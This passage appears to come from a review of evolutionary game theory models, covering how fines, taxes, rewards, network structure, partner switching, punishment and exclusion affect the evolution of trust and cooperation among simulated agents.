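With r = 0.75, b/c is 7, so full trust needs no fine when k is below 5. Lim and Capraro call it synergy when a fine and a network together sustain trust that neither would sustain alone. However, in the row for k = 30, roughly the average degree of the film-actor network mentioned earlier, the network reduces the required fine by less than a tenth.

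### When the network gets in the way

The last row shows interference, where the network makes a fine less effective. When r is below 4/11 and k is small, the institution has to meet a stricter condition:

f > [k² + k − 2k²r − 4kr + 6r] / (k² + k − 3)

With r = 0.1 and k = 3, the fine needed to keep out non-investing cheats is 9.6/9, or about 1.07. These cheats are the lesser threat in a well-mixed population.

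When either kind of cheat meets a full truster, the cheat's payoff minus the truster's is 2 − f. Among themselves, investing cheats keep betraying one another and paying fines, so they earn −f, and a larger fine hurts them inside their clusters as well as at the edges. Non-investing cheats never trust each other, so they have nothing to betray and earn 0. They pay fines only where they border investors. Trusters do better among themselves by only 2r, or 0.2 in this example, which is too little to offset what they lose at the border. At k = 3 the correction therefore favours the non-investing cheats.

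By the same formula, interference occurs only when r is small, below 0.2 for k = 3 and below 0.12 for k = 4. When r = 0.1, the required fine is lowest, at 0.81, with about ten neighbours.

### How trust gets started

A fine above the threshold protects full trust once it is established, but a population in which nobody invests must first reach that state. Honest and cheating non-investors both earn 0 there, so their shares change by neutral drift. With r = 0.5, k = 4 and a fine just over 0.25, investing becomes profitable once cheats make up less than about 53% of the population, and full trusters then take over permanently. In a well-mixed population, the share of cheats would have to fall below a third. If the fine is below the threshold, any rise in trust allows cheats to spread, and trust collapses again.

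Drift makes the eventual outcome certain in this model, but reaching it can take very long in a large population. A fine above 4.33, more than 17 times the minimum, would let full trusters spread even if everyone else cheated. Lim and Capraro's threshold is thus better read as the fine needed to maintain trust than to establish it quickly.

### What the tax does to welfare

Every agent pays the same tax, so the tax lowers everyone's payoff without affecting which strategy spreads. Lim and Capraro illustrate this with a tax equal to the fine, r = 0.6 and k = 10. The threshold is then 0.27, and full trusters keep 1.2 − 0.27 = 0.93 per partner, compared with 0.8 in a well-mixed population, where the fine and tax must both be 0.4. If the institution sets both at 0.2, nobody invests and everyone is 0.2 worse off than with no institution. Payoffs are highest just above the threshold, because raising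 the fine and tax further brings no further benefit.

Synergy therefore raises welfare and lowers the fine needed. However, the tax that sustains full trust can exceed the gains from it. With r = 0.1 and k = 3, trusters earn 0.2 and pay 1.07 in tax. If the tax matches the fine, an institution in a well-mixed population benefits its members only if r exceeds one third. The model does not require this match, and a lower tax would leave members better off.

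Wang and colleagues reach a different recommendation because they count the cost of the transition. In their model, the institution aims for a given level of cooperation and pays only for the fines it imposes. Its costs rise with the square of its total spending at each moment. The cheapest policy is a constant fine of twice the minimum, because a fine barely above the minimum changes behaviour so slowly that the institution keeps paying for a long time. Fines also cost the institution less than rewards unless cooperators are very rare at the start. By their formulas, going from 50% to 99% cooperation costs about 18 times as much with rewards as with fines, because the number of agents to reward grows as cooperation spreads.

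Maximising total payoff can favour still other policies. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) models an institution that rewards cooperators, and defines welfare as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. The reward that maximised welfare differed substantially from the one that minimised cost or maximised cooperation. One reason is that a reward is a transfer, so if each unit spent gives a cooperator at least one unit, paying more than the minimum wastes nothing. A larger fine with a matching tax, by contrast, is a pure loss.

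### How far the thresholds travel

How much a network lowers the required fine depends on how agents imitate. Lim and Capraro's correction applies when agents choose among their own strategy and their neighbours' in proportion to success. Wang and colleagues found that if agents instead compare themselves with one random neighbour, the fine must exceed c whatever the value of k. In the example with r = 0.5 and k = 4, the threshold would return to 0.5. If neighbours compete for the place of an agent that has died, the threshold falls to c − b/k, or 0.125. These results all assume weak selection. The comparison rule, under which the network does not lower the fine, is the weak-selection form of a rule used in many simulations.

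Whether trust evolves also depends on the details of the game. Kumar and colleagues found no trust on lattices, whereas Lim and Capraro's condition allows it at k = 4 without a fine if r is above about 0.71. In Kumar and colleagues' version, the trustee can only return money that has already been tripled. Returning it costs the trustee exactly what the other player gains, so b/c is 1 and no network is sparse enough to help.

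Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, raise a different objection to both models. Agents in them copy a neighbour's investing rule and trustee rule at once, though there is no obvious reason why the two should change together. Wang and colleagues instead arranged investors and trustees on a lattice in a chessboard pattern. Each agent played with the four adjacent agents, who had the other role, and copied diagonal neighbours, who had the same role. Trust then survived without any fine, even though returning money was a pure transfer.

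It did so only when trustees returned a moderate share. Investment peaked when they returned about 36% of the tripled money. At 20%, an investor got back only 0.6 for every 1 it sent, so investors died out. At 60%, an honest trustee kept only 1.2 while a cheat kept 3, so cheats spread too fast. In between, honest trustees next to investors earned more than cheats nobody trusted, and the clusters could grow.

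### Rewards that stop working

If fines are unavailable, investors might pay trustees to be honest. *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same kind of chessboard, with 90,000 agents. Investors could pay extra for a reward that went only to trustees who returned a fixed share of the tripled money. Returning 60% costs a trustee 1.8, so one would expect any reward above 1.8 to work, and a larger one to work better.

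With a reward of 2 that cost the investor 0.1, every investor offered it and every trustee was honest. At a reward of 6, all investors still invested, but only about 63% of trustees were honest. At larger rewards, some investors stopped investing. The cause is second-order free-riding. Investors who offer no reward save 0.1 and still benefit from trustees whom others have made honest. They displace the rewarders, and their trustees then return to cheating. A large reward keeps enough trustees honest for these free-riders to survive.

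When trustees returned half the money, rewarding was viable only if it cost less than 0.5, yet trust was most complete when the cost was close to that limit. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when rewarding is expensive, rewarders quickly switch to plain investing, which lets cheats multiply and drive out the plain investors. The remaining rewarders then compete only with non-investors, and beat them. A well-mixed population has no clusters in which this can happen, and trust collapsed there with or without rewards.

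### Institutions with interests of their own

The institution in Lim and Capraro's model is honest and competent, and nobody can evade its tax. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) describes a model in which agents can refuse to pay. The institution announces who has a good reputation but does not fine anyone, and agents in a well-mixed donation game help only those with good reputations. Without the announcements, agents disagree about reputations and cooperation collapses, so they would accept any tax up to the whole gain from cooperating. When helping provides a benefit of b = 3 at a cost of c = 1, and a single judge errs 2% of the time, the maximum tax is 1.96.

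An institution can punish tax evaders without reducing anyone else's payoff by giving them a bad reputation, but it has to find them first. Kessinger and Plotkin proved that evaders who otherwise follow the rules cannot spread if the chance of an audit is greater than the tax divided by the maximum tax. A tax of half the maximum requires auditing more than half the population in every round. Officials may also sell good reputations, so they need to be audited too.

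Bribery also weakens institutions that do impose fines. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, let defectors bribe the members of a punishment pool and found that cooperation could survive under some conditions. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, found that corruption lowers cooperation when cooperators are more inclined than defectors to pay bribes. In Lim and Capraro's terms, bribery reduces the expected fine. If half of all cheats can escape the fine through bribes, the institution must double it to keep the same deterrent.

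An institution may also profit from the cheating it is supposed to prevent, a problem known as institutional moral hazard. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online marketplace that rates sellers and takes a commission on every sale. It uses the payoffs of Lim and Capraro's trust game, with buyers as investors and sellers as trustees. Sellers imitate more successful sellers, and buyers decide whether to buy after seeing the rating.

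In one of their examples r is 0.85 and the commission is 0.72, which leaves an honest seller 0.13 per sale and a cheat 0.28. Suppose the platform gives a good rating to 90% of honest sellers. If it raises the share of cheats who also get one from 10% to 40%, the formulas give these changes once sellers have adapted:

| | 10% of cheats rated good | 40% of cheats rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats among sellers | 8.6% | 12.4% |
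| Visits that end in a sale | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Average payoff to a buyer | 0.69 | 0.62 |

By inflating ratings, the platform earns slightly more, while buyers lose about a tenth of their payoff. But if it gives good ratings to more than about 42% of cheats, honest sellers no longer earn more than cheats, buyers lose confidence, and sales stop. A platform that recognised every honest seller would gain nothing from inflating ratings, but perfect recognition is unrealistic. Where changing the accuracy of ratings costs money, the platform may pay to make cheats harder to spot.

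Ratings become more accurate when the platform sets its own commission. A high commission takes a larger share of an honest seller's margin than of a cheat's, so the platform needs accurate ratings to keep honest sellers in business. This accuracy benefits buyers at the sellers' expense.

### Trust in groups

Many investments involve several investors and several trustees at once. In *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (2018), agents are investors, honest trustees or cheating trustees, and can change role by imitating others. In a well-mixed population, investors survived only if there were no cheating trustees at the start. *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics* (2017) reviews the finding that the outcome on networks depends on their structure, then compares ways of imitating.

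Lim and Masuda kept the four strategies of the two-player model but had each agent play in several groups, one made up of itself and its neighbours and one centred on each neighbour. They compared a square lattice with a network that had a few highly connected hubs, both with 1,024 agents and about four links per agent. Trust could evolve on either network without fines. But when each additional investor raised the return per investor, trust evolved more easily on the lattice and less easily on the network with hubs.

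Their analysis of two linked hubs, one surrounded by full trusters and the other by cheats who do not invest, suggests why. If returns per investor are constant or falling, the trusting hub earns most of its payoff from its many separate partners, whom the cheating hub cannot exploit. If returns per investor are rising, most of the payoff comes from the large group around the trusting hub, which includes the cheating hub. When returns double with each additional investor and investors fill three fifths of the places, very large hubs resist the cheat only if r exceeds 0.71.

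Setting the initial strategies of hubs can also promote trust without a permanent institution. Lim and Masuda started some simulations with full trusters in the best-connected quarter of positions, and trust survived under a much wider range of conditions. Placing honest non-investors there worked about as well, and a random mixture of the two worked best. The intervention happens once and needs no continuing tax, but someone has to identify the hubs and persuade them to adopt these strategies first.

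## Evolutionary models of partner switching

An agent that leaves a defector expects to do better with another partner, so it has a selfish motive that a punisher usually lacks. The effect of leaving on cooperation depends on whom the defector meets next.

### The option to leave

The simplest models have no network. Agents play the donation game in pairs. When a pair breaks up, both members join a pool of unattached agents, and each gets a random new partner from it before the next round. There are no reputations, so agents don't know how a new partner has behaved before.

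Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1 and that cooperators follow Out-for-Tat. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average before chance separates them, and all other pairs part after one round. If half the pool cooperates, a cooperator can expect to meet as many cooperators as defectors. It earns 20 over ten rounds with a cooperator and loses 1 in its single round with a defector, which makes 19 in 11 rounds, or 1.73 a round. A defector earns 3 from a cooperator and 0 from another defector, or 1.5 a round on average. If 80% of the pool cooperates, the cooperator's average rises only to 1.93, while the defector's rises to 2.4.

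| Cooperators in the pool | Cooperators in the whole population | Cooperator's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 61% | 91% | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 80% | 97% | 1.93 | 2.40 |

The outcome depends on who is in the pool, because a defector takes a new partner from it every round. If nearly everyone in the pool cooperates, a defector can exploit a new cooperator each round and earn almost 3 a round. Cooperators can never average more than 2, so full cooperation cannot last. But defectors also build up in the pool, because they return to it every round, while paired cooperators return only about once every ten rounds. When the two types earn the same, defectors are 9% of the population but 39% of the pool, so they often meet each other. If their share of the population rises above 9%, they earn less than cooperators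 and decline again.

*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) analyses this game with eight strategies. Each agent always cooperates or always defects, and its strategy sets whether it stays or leaves after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. The stable mixture consists of Out-for-Tat and defectors who leave other defectors. By the paper's formula, this mixture can exist only if cooperating pairs last more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds on average. With c = 1, that threshold is four rounds for b = 3, nine for b = 2 and 25 for b = 1.5.

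Universal defection is also stable. In the ten-round example, cooperators have to reach about 9% of the population before they earn more than defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 agents and gave 5% of newcomers a random strategy. Cooperation failed when cooperating pairs could expect less than about five rounds together, and became dominant when they could expect more than about 19. In between, the population could settle in either state and sometimes moved from one to the other. At about ten rounds, 68% of pairs in the cooperative state consisted of two cooperators, whereas the formula gives 86% when random changes are negligible.

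Cooperation emerged in stages when the population started with only cooperators who never leave their partners. Defectors who stay with cooperators and exploit them took over first. As their victims became scarce, Out-for-Tat spread because its users left each defector after losing one round and kept the good partners they found.

### The cost of starting again

An agent can also combine leaving with other behaviour, such as waiting a round before it cooperates. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) shows that a population is not stable if everyone in it cooperates from the first round of every partnership, however severely they treat defectors later. This is because an agent that defects and leaves at once would earn b in every round, while the others earn b − c.

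One solution is to begin each partnership with mutual defection and cooperate only with a partner who stays. Theorists call this initial period of defection the trust-building phase. Let δ be the probability that a pair survives to the next round, which acts as the discount factor. In a population that defects for one round and then cooperates, agents average 2δ per round when b = 3 and c = 1. A cheat defects in the first two rounds, exploiting its partner in the second, and then leaves for a new partner, averaging 3δ/(1 + δ) per round. With δ = 0.9, partnerships last ten rounds on average if neither agent leaves, and the others earn 1.8 per round while the cheat earns only 1.42. If δ is below 0.5, one round of defection is too short to deter cheats.

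In *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025) generalise the point to other two-player games. A player who can leave escapes any punishment by its current partner, so a convention in which players resist temptation must give new partners lower payoffs at the start than later. Because newcomers are anonymous, honest agents receive these lower payoffs too. Izquierdo and Izquierdo also proved that when pairs are likely enough to continue, stable conventions can bring average payoffs close to any level between the lowest a player can be held to and the highest both can share. In the running example, this range is 0 to 2, so the option to leave permits cooperation but does not guarantee it.

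Delays in finding a partner can provide the same deterrent. Suppose an agent spends one round alone, earning 0, before each new partnership. A defector who exploits a cooperator every time gets 3 every two rounds, or 1.5 a round. Cooperators who stay together for ten rounds earn 20 in 11 rounds, or 1.82 a round, so defectors cannot invade even if everyone cooperates from the start. Izquierdo and colleagues likewise found that delays and poor payoffs for unattached agents did not reduce cooperation, because defectors change partners more often. A penalty imposed only on the agent who leaves would work differently, since cooperators would have to incur it to get away from defectors.

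### Leaving compared with retaliation

The best-known alternative to leaving is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Izquierdo and colleagues had earlier studied a model in which agents could both leave and retaliate. The population ended up mostly Out-for-Tat and defectors, with only a small number of Tit-for-Tat agents. An agent that stays with a defector and defects in return earns 0 for as long as the pair lasts, while one that leaves may lose 1 to another defector but may also find a partner with whom it earns 2 a round.

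Even so, the option to leave could reduce cooperation overall, because it lets cheats escape retaliation. Graser and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of 100 agents with and without the option. Each strategy was a small machine that changed state in response to the partner's actions, and its current state determined whether the agent cooperated, defected or left. Mutation could combine these states into almost any rule. The simulations covered benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95. For every combination, cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it, and it was 42% higher on average. That average would be smaller if the simulations included more cases with very large benefits.

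Part of the gain arises because populations can escape universal defection more easily. Among defectors, an agent that leaves after every round earns the same as one that stays, so leaving can spread by drift. Once leaving is common, an agent can defect for one round and then cooperate with anyone who stays. Such agents recognise each other by staying, and they can invade however short partnerships are. Without the option to leave, a population can escape universal defection only if δ is high enough.

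Leaving can also make established cooperation more robust. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) compared two strategies in a working paper with the same title. Both defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, "leavers" go and "retaliators" stay and defect for the rest of the partnership. Their payoff formulas give the following results against agents who always defect and never leave, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8:

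| | Leavers | Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a lone defector among them | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Their own payoff when half the population defects | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| Share of the population they need to outearn defectors | 5% | 12.5% |

Retaliators contain a lone defector better than leavers do, because a retaliator that has been exploited once stays with the defector and retaliates, which keeps it from exploiting others. Leavers free the defector to find new victims, though it still earns less than the 1.6 that leavers earn with each other. When defectors are common, leavers do better because they find other leavers and stay with them, which creates assortment. If leavers and retaliators compete directly, retaliators have the advantage only when defectors are so common that both strategies are already losing to them.

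No arrangement in these simulations is permanent. As with peer punishers, agents who leave or retaliate against defectors can be replaced through drift by cooperators who do neither, and defectors then return. Leavers resist this better than retaliators only if defectors tend to arrive while some agents who respond to them remain. When mutations are so rare that the other cooperators have completely taken over before a defector appears, the two strategies are equally vulnerable.

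### Switching on a network

On a network, an agent can replace one partner while keeping the others. Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents. At the start, half were cooperators and all had the same number of randomly placed links. At each step, either an agent reconsidered its strategy or two neighbours reconsidered their link, and the switching share w set the odds.

When an agent reconsiders its strategy, it picks a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying is given by the payoff-difference formula described earlier, with β = 0.005 and each agent's payoff summed over all its links.

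When two neighbours reconsider their link, each wants to keep it only if the other cooperates. This is true even of defectors, who want someone to exploit. Two cooperators therefore keep their link. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The same formula decides between them, and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. If the cooperator does, it moves the link to a random neighbour of the defector. Two defectors both want to leave, so one of them moves the link to a random neighbour of the other, who loses it. The total number of links stays constant, and an agent never loses its only link.

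The cooperator chooses a neighbour of the defector because it knows only its local surroundings. Defectors also try to attach themselves to cooperators, so a defector's neighbours are a reasonable place to look for a cooperator.

The hardest case that Santos and colleagues examined has b = 2 and c = 1. If a cooperator and a defector each have 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 30. When the cooperator compares itself with the defector, it copies the defector 54% of the time. When the two dispute their link, the cooperator wins 46% of the time. Defectors thus have a slight advantage in both kinds of update. But the cooperator still gets to leave the defector in nearly half of the disputes, and link updates never separate two cooperators.

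Links between cooperators therefore accumulate, provided the agents don't become defectors first. If a cooperator and a defector have 30 neighbours each, the cooperator earns more once its cooperating neighbours outnumber the defector's by more than 15, and imitation then favours cooperation. If strategies change too quickly relative to links, defectors take over before cooperators have gathered enough cooperating partners.

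With 30 links per agent and a b/c of only 2, cooperators eliminated defectors when there were more than about four link updates for each strategy update (w = 0.8). The b/c > k rule for fixed networks would require a ratio above 30. Without switching, the results matched those of a well-mixed population.

The threshold rises with the number of links, because each agent has more links to sort. It also rises with β, because a stronger response to payoff differences makes cooperators copy successful defectors more readily. With 30 links each, 1,000 agents share 15,000 links. At w = 0.8, a typical link is reviewed only about once for every four times an agent reconsiders its strategy. This slow sorting can be enough because copying is nearly random at β = 0.005. The figure of 0.8 is therefore specific to this number of links and this value of β.

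Switching also changes the shape of the network. Near the threshold, the few surviving cooperators attract many links and become hubs, which gives them high payoffs and makes others copy them. At higher switching speeds, more cooperators survive and compete for the same links, so differences in degree shrink.

### Networks that agents build themselves

In the model by Santos and colleagues, the number of links is fixed and a new partner cannot refuse. *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007) drops both assumptions. Its agents start without any links. Now and then, an agent tries to cut a link, which it can do alone, or create one, which requires the other agent's consent. From time to time, an agent also copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours, and it occasionally makes mistakes.

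Each additional link costs more to maintain than the last. In one version, k links cost 0.05k² in total, mutual cooperation yields 1, mutual defection yields 0.1, an exploited cooperator gets 0 and the temptation payoff T is 1.2. A cooperator gains from keeping up to ten cooperating partners, because the tenth link costs 0.95 and an eleventh would cost 1.05. It also gains from cutting any link to a defector. A defector is willing to keep a link to another defector only if it has no other partner.

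These costs leave many defectors isolated, which makes it possible to convert them to cooperation. Suppose a defector with no other links connects to a cooperator who has three cooperating partners. The defector earns 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15, while the cooperator earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 despite being exploited. The defector then copies the cooperator, its only neighbour, because the cooperator earns more. If the defector were also linked to the other three cooperators, it would earn 4, and they might copy it instead.

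Meeting new partners through existing ones reduced cooperation in this model. These introductions create groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and a defector in such a group earns more than the cooperators around it. Tight groups help cooperation less here than on fixed networks, because cooperators can also stay together by cutting links to defectors.

Partner switching did not guarantee cooperation. Over 10,000 random combinations of parameters, an average of 27% of agents cooperated. The average was 37% where each link took a large deduction from agents' payoffs and 19% where the deduction was small. Small deductions let some agents collect many partners. If one of these agents defects by mistake, it gets a high payoff, and its neighbours copy it before they can all leave. Cooperation then collapses and has to recover. Large deductions prevent many of these collapses but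 also reduce payoffs directly, so a more cooperative population can still have a lower total payoff.

For the parameter values Hanaki and colleagues examined, cooperation was low with 100 agents, rose sharply towards 1,000 and then levelled off. Together with Santos and colleagues' results, this contradicts Dasgupta and Musolesi's claim that partner selection does little in large groups, if "large" refers to the whole population. Each agent only has to monitor its own partners, however many strangers there are. In both models, having many partners per agent made cooperation harder.

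### Information about strangers

Findings differ on whether knowing how a stranger has behaved helps cooperation. *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* summarises earlier theoretical work on changing networks as finding that information about reputations and fast rewiring are important determinants of cooperation. But Hanaki and colleagues found that average cooperation was about 9 percentage points lower when agents could see a candidate's last action before accepting a link.

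The conversion of defectors again explains this result. Informed cooperators protect themselves by refusing to link to defectors, but this also prevents isolated defectors from seeing how successful cooperation can be. The result depends on agents copying their most successful neighbour. Where defectors do not learn from contact with cooperators, accepting a stranger risks exploitation with no chance of converting a defector, so information should be more useful.

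Distrust had a different effect from information. Some agents judged strangers by their experience with all their partners, and others only by their experience with earlier strangers. The second rule made agents more suspicious and raised cooperation. Defectors lose partners more often, so they are overrepresented among agents looking for new ones, as they are in the pool of the option-to-leave models. Agents who count their long-standing partners when judging strangers are therefore too optimistic. Suspicious agents estimate the risk better and accept fewer links, which also keeps the network sparse.

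### Who chooses the switching rule

Izquierdo and colleagues included agents who stay with everyone, leave everyone or leave only cooperators, and Out-for-Tat, which cooperates and leaves defectors, still spread. They also proved that no other cooperating strategy on their list earns more than Out-for-Tat, whatever the mixture of strategies in the pool. For the decision to leave, these results weaken the common objection that cooperators in such models leave defectors only because the modeller has told them to.

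The choice of strategies matters more for the final state. A strategy that defects first and then cooperates with anyone who stays can invade the mixture of Out-for-Tat and defectors, but it is not among the eight. Graser and colleagues allowed these strategies and many others, and cooperation still increased. The evidence that leaving helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture of cooperators and defectors. None of these models includes agents who also pay to fine defectors.

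On networks, a more serious concern is that the result depends on the speed of switching, and Santos and colleagues gave every agent the same speed. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) let the speed evolve in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*. Each agent had its own willingness to switch, between 0 and 1, and agents who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its willingness. Cooperators who switched quickly spread when competition with defectors was close, at temptation payoffs between 1.8 and 2.1 times the reward for mutual cooperation. At lower temptations, cooperators soon had satisfactory partners, so speed hardly mattered to them.

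Defectors evolved to switch partners quickly at every level of temptation, because they can never form a link that satisfies both sides. Fast switching helped them survive, but it also helped cooperators. In simulations where only defectors switched, cooperators did better than on a fixed network, because the defectors' moves gave some agents many more links than others. Cooperators did better still when they switched too.

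Agents in this model can choose to react slowly, but they cannot exceed a maximum speed. Van Segbroeck and colleagues set the maximum at W = 5 when willingness evolved, above the threshold of about 4 for populations with 30 links per agent. Evolution can therefore favour agents who use their opportunities to leave, but the modeller decides how often those opportunities arise.

The modeller also decides whom an agent can meet after leaving a partner. *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) points out that models of active partner choice often let agents pick anyone without that partner's consent and observe everyone's past decisions. It also reports that defection quickly took over among reinforcement learners when random rewiring replaced active choice. The imitators in Santos and colleagues' model did not need a free choice of partner or information about the whole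 population, but their new partners could not refuse them.

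## Evolutionary models in which agents can both punish and switch

An agent that can leave a defector has less reason to give up some of its payoff to punish it, and a defector that can leave a punisher may escape further punishment. Takesue (2017), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on the network with punishment*, studied these effects in a simulated network of 50,000 agents with an average of eight links each.

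At the start, a third of the agents are cooperators, a third defectors and a third punishers. Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T = 1.15 from a cooperator, who gets 0, and two defectors both get 0. Punishers also cooperate, and they lose g = 0.05 each time they impose a fine f on a defector.

A fraction w of events change links. A random agent compares one of its neighbours with a random stranger, whose strategy it knows, and replaces the neighbour if the stranger would bring it a higher payoff. Cooperators and punishers therefore replace defectors with agents who cooperate. Defectors look for agents to exploit and replace punishers with plain cooperators, who won't fine them. In the remaining events, one agent on a randomly chosen link may copy the other's strategy, depending on their total payoffs (β = 0.1). Rare random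 changes of strategy prevent any of the three types from disappearing permanently.

### Strong fines or fast switching

With a fine of 0.51, punishers keep defection low even when links rarely change. A defector then gets 0.64 from a punisher, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

With a fine of 0.17, the defector gets 0.98, which is still less than 1, but the punisher gets −0.05 from the same game. Agents in this model copy neighbours who earn more, so defectors spread despite the fine when links change slowly. Once the switching rate w passes a threshold, cooperation jumps, and plain cooperators outnumber punishers by about two to one. If switching is fast enough, defectors decline whatever the size of the fine. Otherwise, the fine has to be about 0.35 for them to decline.

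### Why cooperators outnumber punishers

In Takesue's simulations with w = 0.4 and a fine of 0.17, cooperators earned more per game than punishers only in the early stages, and less after that. Second-order free-riding may therefore not explain the two-to-one ratio, even though cooperators keep the 0.05 that punishers give up to punish.

The reversal begins when defectors cut their links to punishers and link to cooperators instead. Punishers then have mostly cooperative partners and seldom lose payoff by punishing, while cooperators are exploited more often. Cooperators and punishers also keep leaving defectors, who therefore play fewer games and earn lower payoffs than either group. This gives defectors reason to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, most of whom are cooperators who do not punish.

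Suppose a defector is linked to three cooperators, one punisher and one other defector, and earns 4.43. Each cooperator has ten links, two of them to defectors, and earns 8, or 0.80 per game. The punisher has eight links, one of them to a defector, and earns less in total (6.95) but more per game (0.87). The defector has a 59% chance of copying a cooperator it compares itself with, and a 56% chance of copying the punisher if it compares itself with that. Because it has three cooperators to compare itself with and only one punisher, it is about three times as likely to become a cooperator as a punisher. If it becomes a cooperator, the cooperators linked to it gain a partner who cooperates.

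More cooperators than punishers also become defectors, but an even larger number of defectors become cooperators. When Takesue set the cost of punishing to zero, cooperators still outnumbered punishers if switching was fast. Larger fines narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

This complicates the usual complaint that cooperators free-ride on punishers, because here punishers drive defectors towards cooperators. But cooperators gain from this only if agents copy those they are linked to. If defectors could copy anyone in the population, links to them would expose cooperators to more exploitation without converting more defectors. Takesue suggests that later work vary the updating rule and include antisocial punishment, which the model leaves out. As in Santos and colleagues' model, switching also worked less well when agents had many links.

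### Time and the supply of partners

Takesue's agents lose no payoff by leaving a partner and have thousands of strangers to choose from. *Coevolution between positive reciprocity, punishment, and partner switching in repeated interactions* (Wubs, Bshary and Lehmann, 2016) varies both conditions and adds reciprocity, meaning that agents can defect in response to defection.

In each round, two partners play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Either may then leave, which costs each of them 1 and returns both to a pool of unattached agents. If they stay together, each may pay 1 to impose a fine of 2 on the other. An agent that has been fined can ignore the fine, leave, or change its behaviour. There are 92 distinguishable strategies, including some that punish cooperators. Strategies that earn more leave more offspring.

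The table shows which way of responding to defectors was most common among cooperative strategies.

| Setting | Reciprocity | Punishment | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population of 10,000 | 4–6 rounds | 7–9 rounds | 10 rounds or more |
| Separate groups, 30 rounds | – | Fewer than about 300 members | About 300 members or more |
| Separate groups, 30 rounds, a fine changes behaviour for only 5 rounds | 53–75 members | Up to 52 members | 76 members or more |

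The first row reflects how long each response takes to produce a gain. A reciprocator that meets a committed defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent that leaves loses 2, including the cost of leaving, and needs two rounds with a cooperator to recover. A punisher also loses 2 at first. If the fine reforms its partner, it gains 1 in every later round, but if the partner ignores the fine, the punisher loses 2 in every round because it keeps cooperating. Reciprocity therefore suits short lives, and punishment does well in somewhat longer ones. In still longer lives, agents that leave have time to find a cooperator and stay with it, while some punishers remain stuck with defectors that never reform. When leaving cost 5, switching needed about 70 rounds to prevail.

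In a small group, an agent that leaves a defector may soon meet it again, because if no other pair breaks up, the two have nobody else to pair with. Punishment beat leaving in groups of up to 28, even when leaving was free and fines worked for only five rounds. This is almost the reverse of Dasgupta and Musolesi's view that partner selection works in small groups while large ones need punishment.

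Punishment succeeds in the second row under the generous assumption that one fine can reform a defector for life. Wubs and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, since biologists have found few examples of punishment between animals of equal strength. Their best example of animals choosing between punishment and switching comes from reef fish, which visit cleaner fish to have their parasites eaten. Cleaners sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. Clients with access to several cleaning stations then go elsewhere, while clients without that choice punish the cleaner.

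### Movement without choice

An agent's partners can also change for reasons unrelated to their behavior. In *Effects of punishment in a mobile population playing the prisoner's dilemma game* (Amor and Fort, 2011), each of 1,000 agents on a plane moves a fixed distance in a random direction every round, then plays with everyone within a distance of 1, about four others on average. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, and a defector gets T against a cooperator.

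This kind of movement harms cooperation by breaking up clusters of cooperators. With T = 1.1 and steps of 0.2, everyone eventually defected, but when cooperators paid 1 to fine defectors 3 after just one in ten of their meetings, everyone eventually cooperated. The average fine was then 0.3 per meeting, three times the 0.1 that a defector gained by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. Punishment also raised the step size up to which full cooperation was possible from about 0.2 to about 0.7, though only at low temptations.

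Indiscriminate punishment undid this benefit. Amor and Fort also let agents fine each other after any other kind of meeting, including those between two cooperators. When agents did this after one such meeting in 20, cooperation still won, but average payoffs ended a fifth lower because cooperators kept fining one another. When they did it after one in 10, as often as they fined defectors, everyone defected and average payoffs fell below zero.

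### Exclusion by the group

Exclusion combines features of punishment and partner switching. It ends a relationship, as switching does, but the defector must leave while the cooperators stay together. It also lowers the defector's payoff, as a fine does.

The difference between leaving and excluding matters most in groups. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulated 100 agents, repeatedly sorting them into groups of about five candidates for a public goods game. Agents knew one another's reputations, which rose by one point when they contributed and fell by one point when they didn't. In some versions, candidates judged the group and decided whether to join, while in others the group judged the candidates and could turn them away. Agents outside the group earned 0.

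Cooperation never evolved when candidates could join a group freely, however they judged the group. A defector can't lose by joining because it contributes nothing, so only cooperators have a reason to stay away. A cooperator that stays away avoids exploitation but gives up the gains from cooperating, and defectors can still join the next promising group.

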